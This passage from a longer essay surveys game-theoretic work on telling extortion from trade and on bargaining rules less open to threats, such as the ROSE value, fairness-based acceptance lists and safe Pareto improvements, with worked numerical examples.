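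### Who gains from being known to refuse?

A reply to Armstrong's post suggests looking at reputations instead. In extortion, the target is better off if the other side knows the target will refuse, while in trade, the target is better off if the other side knows the target will accept.

In a blackmail case that Schwarz recounts, Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and is thinking of demanding hush money. If he exposed her as a blackmailer, both would suffer, so once she asks, he is better off paying. She can foresee this, so she asks. If she knew that he would expose her however much he would suffer, she would not ask.

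Suppose Ana will threaten Ben only if she expects him to give in. He gets −1 if she knows he will give in and 0 if she knows he will refuse, so her threat is extortion. When she offers mutual help instead, he gets 2 if she knows he will accept and 0 if she knows he will refuse, so her offer is trade. This test doesn't require a theory of rights or norms, but it does require its own hypothetical about what Ana would do if she expected Ben to refuse.

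The test's result also depends on which deals Ana knows Ben will refuse. If he refuses every deal, he gets 0 instead of 0.5, so the throffer looks like trade. If he refuses only deals backed by harm, Ana has a reason to propose the friendly deal instead, which gives him 2, so the throffer looks like extortion. But the test gives the same result when Ana bargains hard without mentioning harm, because Ben would also gain from being known to refuse any split worse than (2, 2). The test therefore detects any demand that a firmer partner could have avoided, and such demands are common in legal business.

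### The photographer

Armstrong tries to find the boundary using the example of a photographer who takes a picture of an adulterous couple and sells it back to them for a lot of money. If the photographer took it for that purpose, the natural default is that there is no picture. Publishing it would leave the couple worse off than that default, so by the tree this is extortion, provided the photographer loses something by publishing. The reputation test gives the same answer, because a photographer who knew the couple would never pay would not have bothered to take the picture.

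Now suppose the couple happened to be in the background of a picture of somebody else, which the photographer was going to publish anyway, so the default is publication. The photographer gives something up by suppressing the picture and can reasonably charge for it. A reputation for refusing to pay wouldn't help the couple, since the picture would appear regardless. By both tests, this is trade. Armstrong asks whether an unreasonable fee would make a difference. If the default is publication, the deal is still trade under the tree, but the couple would gain from being known to refuse high fees and pay low ones.

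The tests can give different answers when the photographer deliberately works near places where couples meet in secret, hoping for extra income. If we take the choice of location as given, the picture would have existed anyway, and the tree suggests trade. But a photographer who knew that couples didn't pay would have worked elsewhere, so the reputation test suggests extortion.

In Armstrong's last version, no photographer chooses a location for this reason, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and leave the business. One couple gains nothing by refusing, because the photographer in front of them isn't responding to incentives. But if all couples refused, photographers in these locations would lose their advantage, and there would be fewer of them. The result of the reputation test therefore depends on whether it is applied to one couple or to all couples together.

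Blackmail is also a problem for the moral baseline. Stevens compares two blackmailers. One threatens to tell the press about an affair, and the other threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. The first revelation would be wrong and the second may be a duty, but both proposals are clearly threats. The reputation test explains why, as long as neither blackmailer would have revealed anything without some hope of payment.

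The table below applies Armstrong's tree to Ana and Ben, taking the default to be what Ana would now do if no deal were possible. In every row except the last, she demands Ben's help without helping him.

| Ana's policy | Armstrong's tree | Reputation test |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens harm only if she expects Ben to give in | Extortion | Extortion |
| She harms anyone who refuses, even if she expected the refusal | Extortion | Trade |
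| She has always enjoyed harming Ben and offers to stop | Trade | Trade |
| She learned to enjoy it because she expected Ben to give in | Trade | Extortion |
| She offers help in return for help | Trade | Trade |

The reputation test works better when Ana has manufactured her default, because it is based on what she would have done before she changed. If she would punish even a refusal she had foreseen, the tree works better. Ben can't deter her by refusing in that case, so a reputation for refusing only gets him hurt. But it would be strange to call her demand a trade, since he would have been better off without her.

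### When does a threat pay?

Whether a reputation for refusing deters anyone depends on what threateners stand to gain and lose. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who have $10,000 each. By pressing a button, Alice could wipe out everything Bob has, though this would cost her $500. She threatens to do so unless he pays her $1000. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives three conditions under which extortion works well:

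- The threatener can gain a lot compared with what they can lose.
- The target can gain little by refusing compared with what they can lose.
- The threat does much more harm to the target than to the threatener.

Alice threatens to press a button unless Bob pays her $1000. Pressing it would cost her $500 and him $10,000. By refusing, Bob saves $1000 if she is bluffing but loses an extra $9000 if she isn't. If she always carries out the threat, she makes money on average as long as Bob pays more than a third of the time.

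Now suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2000 of Alice's money and $1000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button effectively costs her $2500 and him $11,000. She then needs him to give in more than 71% of the time.

How much Ana gains from a threat depends on what she gives up by making it. If she couldn't help Ben, her alternative to threatening him would be no deal, and she could demand his help in return for leaving him alone. If she can help him, her alternative is the friendly deal, and the threat raises her payoff only from 2 to 2.5.

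| Threat | Threatener's gain ÷ loss | Target's gain ÷ loss from refusing | Target's harm ÷ threatener's harm | Threat pays if target gives in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% |
| Alice's button, if Bob would retaliate | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 71% |
| Ana's harm, if she can't help Ben | 3 | 0.11 | 10 | 25% |
| Ana's harm, if she gives up a friendly deal | 0.17 | 0.14 | 4 | 86% |

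Being a good trading partner protects Ben more than a retaliatory button protects Bob. Baumann similarly suggests that, among people who can meet, potential targets should be cooperative so that anyone who threatens them loses future trade. This suggests that in a large world, the agents most at risk are those who have something to give but want nothing the threatener can easily provide.

The tests also differ on Bob's button. Alice would gain from being known to ignore it, because Bob would then have no reason to spend $1000 on pressing it. By the reputation test, Bob is therefore extorting her. By Armstrong's tree, which seems right here, he isn't, because he asks only that she leave his money alone, and doing so leaves her no worse off than the default.

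Baumann treats retaliation as separate from both trade and extortion, and tentatively defines the default as what you would do if you were just maximising your own utility, which is the non-interaction baseline again. Even this default gives odd results. It makes a law that punishes people for failing to rescue someone in an emergency technically extortion if a selfish person wouldn't have helped, though most people approve of such laws. Baumann suggests that people may instead be asking whether a practice leaves the average person better off than if it did not exist. Rescue laws and proportionate retaliation would often pass this test, and extortion generally fails it.

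### Extortion and brinkmanship

In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong argues that threats to hurt someone (extortion) and threats to wreck a deal (brinkmanship) work differently when other people are watching. He admits that neither term exactly matches its ordinary use. A gang that demands protection money practises extortion, and a country that threatens to abandon trade talks unless it gets better terms practises brinkmanship.

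Suppose Alice has twenty targets like Bob. If one refuses, she has a reason to press the button even if nothing could change that target's mind, because the others will see her do it. Spending $500 to do so is worthwhile if it persuades one more person to pay $1000. Armstrong thinks an extorter may even want somebody to resist, since one example can frighten everyone else into paying in full. If Alice threatens all twenty and always carries out her threats, she makes money unless at least 14 refuse.

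If Alice wrecks a deal in front of an audience, other potential partners will offer her fewer and worse deals. A partner who insists on fair terms can therefore expect her to back down. Carrying out an extortion threat in public has the opposite effect, because people can avoid dealing with a brinkman but not with an extorter.

Armstrong distinguishes four cases by the number of agents on each side:

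| Who can threaten whom | Extortion | Brinkmanship |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener, one target | Depends on the individuals | Much the same as extortion |
| One threatener, many targets | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many threateners, one target | The target has strong reasons to resist | Ineffective |
| Many threateners, many targets | Hard to predict, with several stable outcomes | Ineffective |

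The Cold War superpowers are an example of a single pair, because neither could leave the contest and no third power of similar size was watching. A government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists is an example of one target facing many threateners. If it gives in once, others will threaten it too, but the terrorists have no other target to impress by carrying out a threat.

These results assume that everyone has roughly the same idea of a fair deal. If ideas of fairness vary, a brinkman can reject some deals without seeming excessive, and partners have reason not to be too strict.

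A commenter raised Walmart's pressure on its suppliers for very low prices, which looks like successful brinkmanship. Armstrong replied that it is closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer can't walk away. Suppose it costs Walmart $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier will go below $10. If Walmart publicly rejects a $10.50 offer from a supplier it has already investigated, it must spend at least $11 to replace that supplier, a loss it accepts to build a reputation.

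In the same discussion, Armstrong proposed that a threat is extortion if it would be worth making and carrying out even against someone certain to refuse. This is almost the reverse of the earlier reputation test, which counts a threat as extortion if a known refuser would be left alone. The two tests assume different numbers of refusers. If only one target among twenty refuses, Alice hurts that target to frighten the others, but if all twenty are known to refuse, she has nobody left to frighten. As with the photographers, the target's best reputation depends on whether everyone else in the same position shares it.

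### If nobody is watching

Ana gains nothing by making an example of Ben, because no other target will see it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat credible: binding oneself, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. Without contact, these methods can influence Ben only if he infers that Ana is using them from what he knows about agents like her.

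If Ana and Ben each reason about many similar agents, the correlation between those agents' decisions can partly replace the audience that an isolated pair lacks. If all agents in Ben's position decide alike, they act as one target facing many threateners, the case where a target has the strongest reason to resist. If agents in Ana's position decide alike while those in Ben's position decide independently, each Ben faces a fixed policy that his own refusal can't affect, and he may do better to give in. If the agents within each group decide alike, we are back to a single pair, where Armstrong expects no clear answer.

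Ben may not need to be correlated with everyone in his position. Ana does better by threatening only if more than 86% of her targets give in. If Ben's decision determines what 15% of them do, their refusal is enough to remove her reason to threaten, even if all the others would give in. If she couldn't help him, she would have no friendly deal to lose, and at least 75% would have to refuse. In both cases, refusal deters Ana only if she estimates the share correctly, because she will never learn whether anyone refused.

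It is uncertain how far the influence of Ben's decision extends. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, describes this kind of influence as a property of particular decisions, not of agents, and expects it to weaken as agents become less alike. Two agents might therefore make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma but respond differently to threats. But Baumann suggests that the decisions of a target and a threatener may be more closely tied than those of two players in a prisoner's dilemma. The best response to a threat depends directly on the threatener, and the best threat depends on the target, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

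For Ana and Ben, as for Row and Column, reading each other's programs doesn't settle who gives way. Baumann cites an argument that the weaker predictor has the advantage, because the stronger one can verify the weaker one's commitments and has to adapt to them. If that is right, Ben could benefit from running a simple program that refuses to give way.

A large world may also contain too many threateners for Ben to satisfy. If ten Alices each demanded $1000 from Bob, paying them all would cost him the full $10,000 he was trying to protect. Baumann tentatively thinks this makes a general policy of refusing more attractive. Similarly, Ben can't give his full effort to every Ana who demands it.

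Ana may have her own reasons not to threaten Ben. Baumann considers the chance that similar agents will threaten her, and also considers an updateless agent, which asks what policy it would have chosen before it knew its position. If it was equally likely to be Ana or Ben, and a unit of utility counts the same for both, the friendly deal is worth 2 on average, while the throffer is worth 1.5 if Ben accepts and −5.5 if he refuses. So the agent would never use extortion, even if it turned out to be Ana. But Armstrong's objection to agreements made before anyone exists applies here too, since the actual Ana was never at risk of being Ben.

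When no one observes an agent's choices, brinkmanship is easier to discourage than threats of harm, because everyone can walk away from a deal. If Ana insists on 2.5 and takes this as evidence that agents like Ben also insist on 2.5, she should expect no deal and a payoff of 0. She doesn't have to imagine herself in Ben's place, because he faces the same decision. He doesn't face a matching decision about whether to threaten harm, because he has no means of harming her.

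## Can the division be made less dependent on the baseline?

Agents who can't agree on a baseline may still be able to reduce its effect on the division. They could ignore any fallback that an agent would choose only to frighten the other, or use a bargaining rule that mostly disregards how bad a failed deal would be. They could remove the incentive to insist on a favourable baseline. Or they could keep the same division and make a failed deal less harmful.

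### Counting only sincere fallbacks

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor proposes counting only sincere fallbacks. The fallbacks must form a correlated equilibrium, and the players split the gains over it evenly. The proposal is meant to replace the threat-based CoCo value, under which players would regret their fallbacks if deals began to fail.

In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player can do better by disobeying it while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players act independently. Correlated equilibria are easier to work with because any mixture of two is also a correlated equilibrium, and computers can find them quickly, while Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute.

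*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game that can illustrate the idea. Two countries each decide whether to send an army to claim an oil-rich desert.

| | Second country claims | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **First country claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a coin toss decides which country is instructed to claim the desert and which is instructed to refrain. The country instructed to refrain gets 0 by obeying and −3 by disobeying, while the country instructed to claim gets 2 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. The coin toss is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and each country expects 1 from it. Always letting the first country claim the desert is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is always letting the second. All three produce the highest possible total, so a deal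 can't increase it, and the choice of fallback determines how it is divided. Diffractor admits having no principled way to make that choice.

The problem mostly disappears when utilities are additively separable. Nothing Ana learns from a signal about Ben's action can change which of her own actions is best for her, so she will disobey any signal to do something else. Apart from ties, the only correlated equilibrium is therefore the non-interaction baseline, which Ana and Ben can reach without a shared signal.

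Diffractor's point about failing deals is weaker if deals rarely fail. Suppose a deal would fail equally often whichever fallback Ana chose. Under the threat baseline, choosing the harmful fallback raises her payoff from 2 to 2.5 when the deal holds and lowers it by 1 when the deal fails. That choice would leave her worse off on average only if more than a third of deals failed.

The commenter who defended harsh fallbacks in the game of chicken has a deeper objection. If Ana chooses her whole policy in advance and Ben's baseline depends on her fallback, she can sincerely choose the harm.

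Harming Ben is an equilibrium choice for Ana if the players choose fallbacks in Nash's threat game, but not if they choose only actions. Diffractor can answer that Ana gains from the harsh policy only if Ben's rule counts it, and a rule that accepts only sincere actions doesn't count it. That answer and the commenter's position are both consistent, but agents who can't communicate would have to adopt the same one.

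### The ROSE value

Sincere fallbacks still jump from (0, 0) to (0.1, −10) if Ana comes to enjoy harming Ben even slightly. Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), removes this jump. It averages over imaginary games in which the players take turns, and is easiest to explain for two players who can pay each other.

In the first game, Ana has the initiative. She chooses her action, expecting Ben to respond with whatever is best for him. She then pays him just enough to do what is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest. The most she can get this way is

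$$e_A=\max_{a_A}\Big[\max_{a_B}(u_A+u_B)-\max_{a_B}u_B\Big]$$

Ben can then make an offer of his own. He guarantees her $e_A$ if she does her part in producing the highest possible total, $S$, and he keeps $S-e_A$. In the second game, Ben has the initiative, so he gets $e_B$ and Ana gets $S-e_B$. Averaging the two games gives

$$x_A=\frac{S+e_A-e_B}{2}\qquad x_B=\frac{S+e_B-e_A}{2}$$

This is the share formula again, except that it uses what each player could extract instead of what each would have without a deal. For Ana, the amounts are as follows:

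| Ana's action | Highest total Ben could then produce | Most Ben could get for himself | What Ana can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does her own work | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She helps Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| She harms Ben | −9 | −10 | 1 |

Ana and Ben each do best with their own work, which lets each of them extract 2. The highest total is 4, so the ROSE value is (2, 2). The CoCo value is (6.5, −2.5).

Harming Ben takes 10 units from what he could get for himself, so Ana has to pay him less. But it also takes 10 units from the total, so she gains nothing and loses 1 by doing the harm. If she lost nothing by doing it, the harm would have no effect at all. Diffractor proves that, for any number of players, the ROSE value stays the same if everyone gets buttons that destroy other players' utility without losing any of their own, however powerful the buttons are. The ROSE value also gives every player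 at least their security level, which an earlier version for larger groups did not always do.

A small change in preferences now has only a small effect. If harming Ben became worth 0.1 to Ana, the ROSE value would move to (2.1, 1.9). Splitting the gains evenly from the sincere fallback would instead give (7.05, −3.05).

### Threats that still work, and bread that nobody pays for

The ROSE value doesn't stop every threat. Suppose Ana can make the harm happen only if Ben does his own work. His best response is then to help her, which leaves him at −1, and she doesn't have to pay him for it. She can now extract 3, and the ROSE value becomes (2.5, 1.5). This value would be the same if the harm reduced Ben's payoff by 1000 units instead of 10. The gain from such a conditional threat depends on how much the threatener can extract, so making the harm worse doesn't increase it.

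One commenter doubts that a bargaining rule should resist all such threats. A homeowner who will fight off anyone trying to steal their gold also makes one of the thief's options worse, and few people would want the thief to ignore that.

Separable utilities give Ben some protection, because how much Ana's action hurts him doesn't depend on what he does. To make a conditional threat from another universe, Ana would have to predict what he does and act on her prediction. Agents who simulate each other might manage this, but agents who rely only on the similarity of their reasoning would find it much harder.

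People who have something to offer face a different problem. In an example from a comment on Diffractor's proposal, Bob has baked some bread, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Alice can only pay him. Since the bread is now worthless to Bob, under the ROSE value Alice pays him a cent for it, even if she wants it very much. Bob can avoid this by phoning her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would have to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 only if she does.

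With separable utilities and money, the formula gives each player what they could produce for themselves plus the whole gain from the other's help. Suppose Ben gets better at helping Ana, raising the value of his help to her from 3 to 5. The ROSE value goes from (2, 2) to (4, 2), while an even split from the non-interaction baseline would give (3, 3). The ROSE value therefore gives Ana little reason to develop better threats, but it also gives Ben little reason to become more useful to her. Distant agents can't communicate to agree on a price before they invest.

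### When the disagreement point stops mattering

Ana and Ben can't really pay each other, so Diffractor compares their units of utility by the exchange rate along the frontier at the proposed deal. In a bargaining problem with a given disagreement point, the player with the initiative demands as much as possible without pushing the other below their disagreement payoff. A ROSE point is a deal in which both players fall short of their largest possible demands by the same amount, measured at that deal's own exchange rate:

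$$w_A(M_A-x_A)=w_B(M_B-x_B)$$

Here $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the largest demands A and B can make, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are weights for which the deal $(x_A, x_B)$ has the highest weighted sum of payoffs. This resembles the equal-sacrifice rule, which needs a way to compare the agents' units, and here the comparison comes from the frontier. The disagreement point affects the result only by limiting what each agent can demand.

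The most Ana can get is 3, which leaves Ben at −1. If his disagreement payoff is −1 or lower, she can demand the full 3, and lowering it further gains her nothing. The Nash solution has no such limit. With the threat baseline, it would let Ana stop helping altogether if her harmful action reduced Ben's payoff by 13 units instead of 10.

The table lists the ROSE points for the three fixed baselines. Its last column gives what Ana and Ben would expect to get if a coin toss decided which of them could dictate the deal, while the other could refuse any deal worse than the baseline.

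| Baseline | Largest demands (Ana, Ben) | ROSE points | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interaction, (0, 0) | 2.67, 2.67 | (2, 2), (2.22, 1.33), (1.33, 2.22) | (1.33, 1.33) |
| Threat, (−1, −10) | 3, 3 | (2, 2), (2.33, 1), (1, 2.33) | (1, 1) |
| Security, (0, −10) | 3, 2.67 | (2, 2), (2.39, 0.83), (1.5, 2.17) | (1.5, 0.83) |

The outcome (2, 2) is a ROSE point under all three baselines. Because it is a corner, it is optimal for any ratio $w_A/w_B$ between 1/3 and 3. At (2, 2), Ana and Ben each fall short of their largest demands by 2/3 under the non-interaction baseline and by 1 under the threat baseline, so equal weights satisfy the condition. Under the security baseline, Ana falls short by 1 and Ben by 2/3, which requires a ratio of 2/3, also within that range.

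Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as the coin toss. The frontier never rises above the straight line through the ROSE point whose slope equals its exchange rate, and the ROSE point is halfway along that line between Ana's largest demand and Ben's. The two deals that a dictator would choose lie on or below the line at those demands, so the coin toss, which averages the two deals, can't be better than the ROSE point for either player.

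The coin toss is a useful benchmark because it gives players no reason to lie about what they want. Some of the earlier results leave Ben worse off than the coin toss would. With the threat baseline, he expects 1 from the coin toss but gets only 0.5 from the Nash solution and 0.92 from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With the security baseline, both solutions give him less than the 0.83 he expects from the coin toss.

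The ROSE rule protects Ben much less if only the disagreement point limits what Ana can demand. In the smooth variant, where helping gets harder the more one does, Ben can always help a little more, so Ana can demand more as his disagreement payoff gets worse. From the threat baseline, the ROSE point is about (3.65, −2.81), which is even worse for Ben than the Nash solution's (3.32, −2.18). If nobody could help beyond level 2, Ana could never demand more than 4, and lowering Ben's disagreement payoff below −4 would make no further difference. Real agents have limited resources, but they would need to estimate each other's limits to know whether the baseline still matters.

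Having several ROSE points is also a problem for agents who can't discuss which one to choose. If Ana aims at (2.33, 1) and Ben at (1, 2.33), each spends two thirds of their effort on helping, and they both get 1.33 instead of 2. Diffractor suggests bargaining over the choice of ROSE point, then over any remaining disagreement, until almost none is left. Distant agents would each have to work through these rounds alone. In this example they could more easily choose (2, 2), because it is symmetric and doesn't change when the baseline does. Other games may have no such obvious choice.

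### When the other side has a different idea of fairness

Agents may also use different rules altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposes a way to deal with this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two programs that know each other's code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

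Suppose the first player thinks (12, 12) is fair, but the second sincerely thinks (11, 13) is. If the first player gave in, others would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. If it refused to deal, each would get only 8. Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like (10, 11) instead. The second player then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first player's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by asking for more. Both players still get more than 8.

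In general, each player lists the deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each step down the list is worse for both players, though the player making the list may lose more. For instance, a list might begin with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The players choose the best deal that both accept, and fall back on a Nash equilibrium if there is none. A player drawing up a list also has to consider the other player's alternatives, because getting only half a deal won't deter the other player from demanding better terms if it can get the other half from someone else.

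A commenter proposes giving each player exactly what the other thinks it deserves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would give (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But the second player then gets 12 even if it asks for 13, so it loses nothing by asking. Yudkowsky points out that if even a few agents would give in, everyone would have a reason to ask for more. A small penalty for excessive demands removes that reason, provided the penalty outweighs what those few would hand over. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

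Suppose Ben thinks (2, 2) is fair, while Ana measures from the threat baseline and thinks (2.5, 0.5) is fair. Under the commenter's version, Ana gets the 2 that Ben allows her and Ben gets the 0.5 that she allows him. She spends about 44% of her effort on helping, and he spends about 81%. With a penalty, they both get slightly less, so Ana would have done better to measure from (0, 0). If she measures from the security baseline and insists on (3, −1), no deal satisfies them both.

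Ben still loses from the disagreement, because he gets at most 0.5 instead of 2. He also needs his own idea of fairness before he can decide how to respond to Ana's. Yudkowsky assumes that some definition of a fair outcome exists. The rule therefore still needs a baseline, but it stops an agent from gaining by choosing a more favourable one than its partner's.

To use the rule, Ben has to know how much Ana is demanding. He can find out if he can simulate her or read her program. If he knows only how common various demands are, he can't help the demanding agents less without also helping the reasonable ones less. Ana then gets the same help whether or not she demands more, so the rule no longer deters her, unless her demand is evidence of what agents like Ben will do.

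### Making failure less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever the default outcome would have been. It does not address which outcome is fair.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's full version of the desert game lets each country send an unarmed leader instead of an army. Neither would normally do this, because a country that sends an army against an unarmed rival gains 5, and the rival loses 5. But suppose both parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions, whose instructions are public and binding. Each parliament tells its commission to use only unarmed leaders and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war, provided the other parliament gives the same instruction.

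The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it the same way. If they would have started a war, two leaders now clash over the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. If one country would have claimed the desert unopposed, it still does. The parliaments have to assume only that their commissions avoid options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure the same way. They don't have to estimate how likely a war was.

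This method can't correct a lopsided deal that is already on the Pareto frontier. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the default outcome is either (4, 0) or (0, 4), but the players could choose (3, 3) instead. If the two defaults are equally likely, always choosing (3, 3) raises both players' expected payoffs. But it isn't a safe improvement, because the player who would have got 4 gets only 3. For the same reason, no safe improvement can raise Ben's payoff when Ana and Ben would have reached (2.5, 0.5) or (3, −1). A safe improvement can help him only if they would have failed to reach a deal.

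Players may also disagree about which safe improvement to make. If the countries could add an outcome in which one of them annexed the desert peacefully after a clash, each would want to be that country. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem for programs that can read each other's code. Each program computes what would happen by default. If the result is inefficient, each names a set of better outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program. They choose from the outcomes that both name, and go back to the default if there are none.

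Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot gives their principals (3, 1), the second gives (1, 3), the third gives (1, 1), and having no meeting gives (0, 0). If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Either assistant can agree to fall back on the third slot without weakening its position, because the other side gets 1 from that slot, the same as it would get by giving in completely.

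DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well with a program that guarantees it the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome as without one. For Ana and Ben, that payoff is −1 each. If Ana would otherwise have carried out her threat, Ben would get at least −1 instead of −10. This prevents most of the damage but doesn't restore the 0 he would have had if neither had thought of trading.

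The result assumes the players believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this assumption open to question in its research agenda. It also notes that each player must be able to verify how the others' programs would have responded to different programs. It wants to rework the 2024 paper's algorithm, which offers its fallback outcome unconditionally and so gives the other side a reason to bargain harder.

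Making failure less harmful can encourage threats. Originally, Ana's threat was worth making only if Ben gave in at least 86% of the time. If a failed threat left them both at 0 instead of (−1, −10), 80% would be enough. Ben may therefore agree to a safe improvement only if Ana's demands don't depend on whether he takes part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is also studying a stricter condition, that her demands should be the same as if she had known in advance that he wouldn't take part.

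Agents who can simulate each other might be able to check such conditions without contact, but agents who rely on similarity alone cannot link their instructions. Suppose Ana replaces her harmful fallback with a harmless one. If Ben correctly infers this, he has no reason to keep conceding to her threat and would return to the friendly deal. Ana would lose the advantage the threat gave her, so she has no reason to switch.
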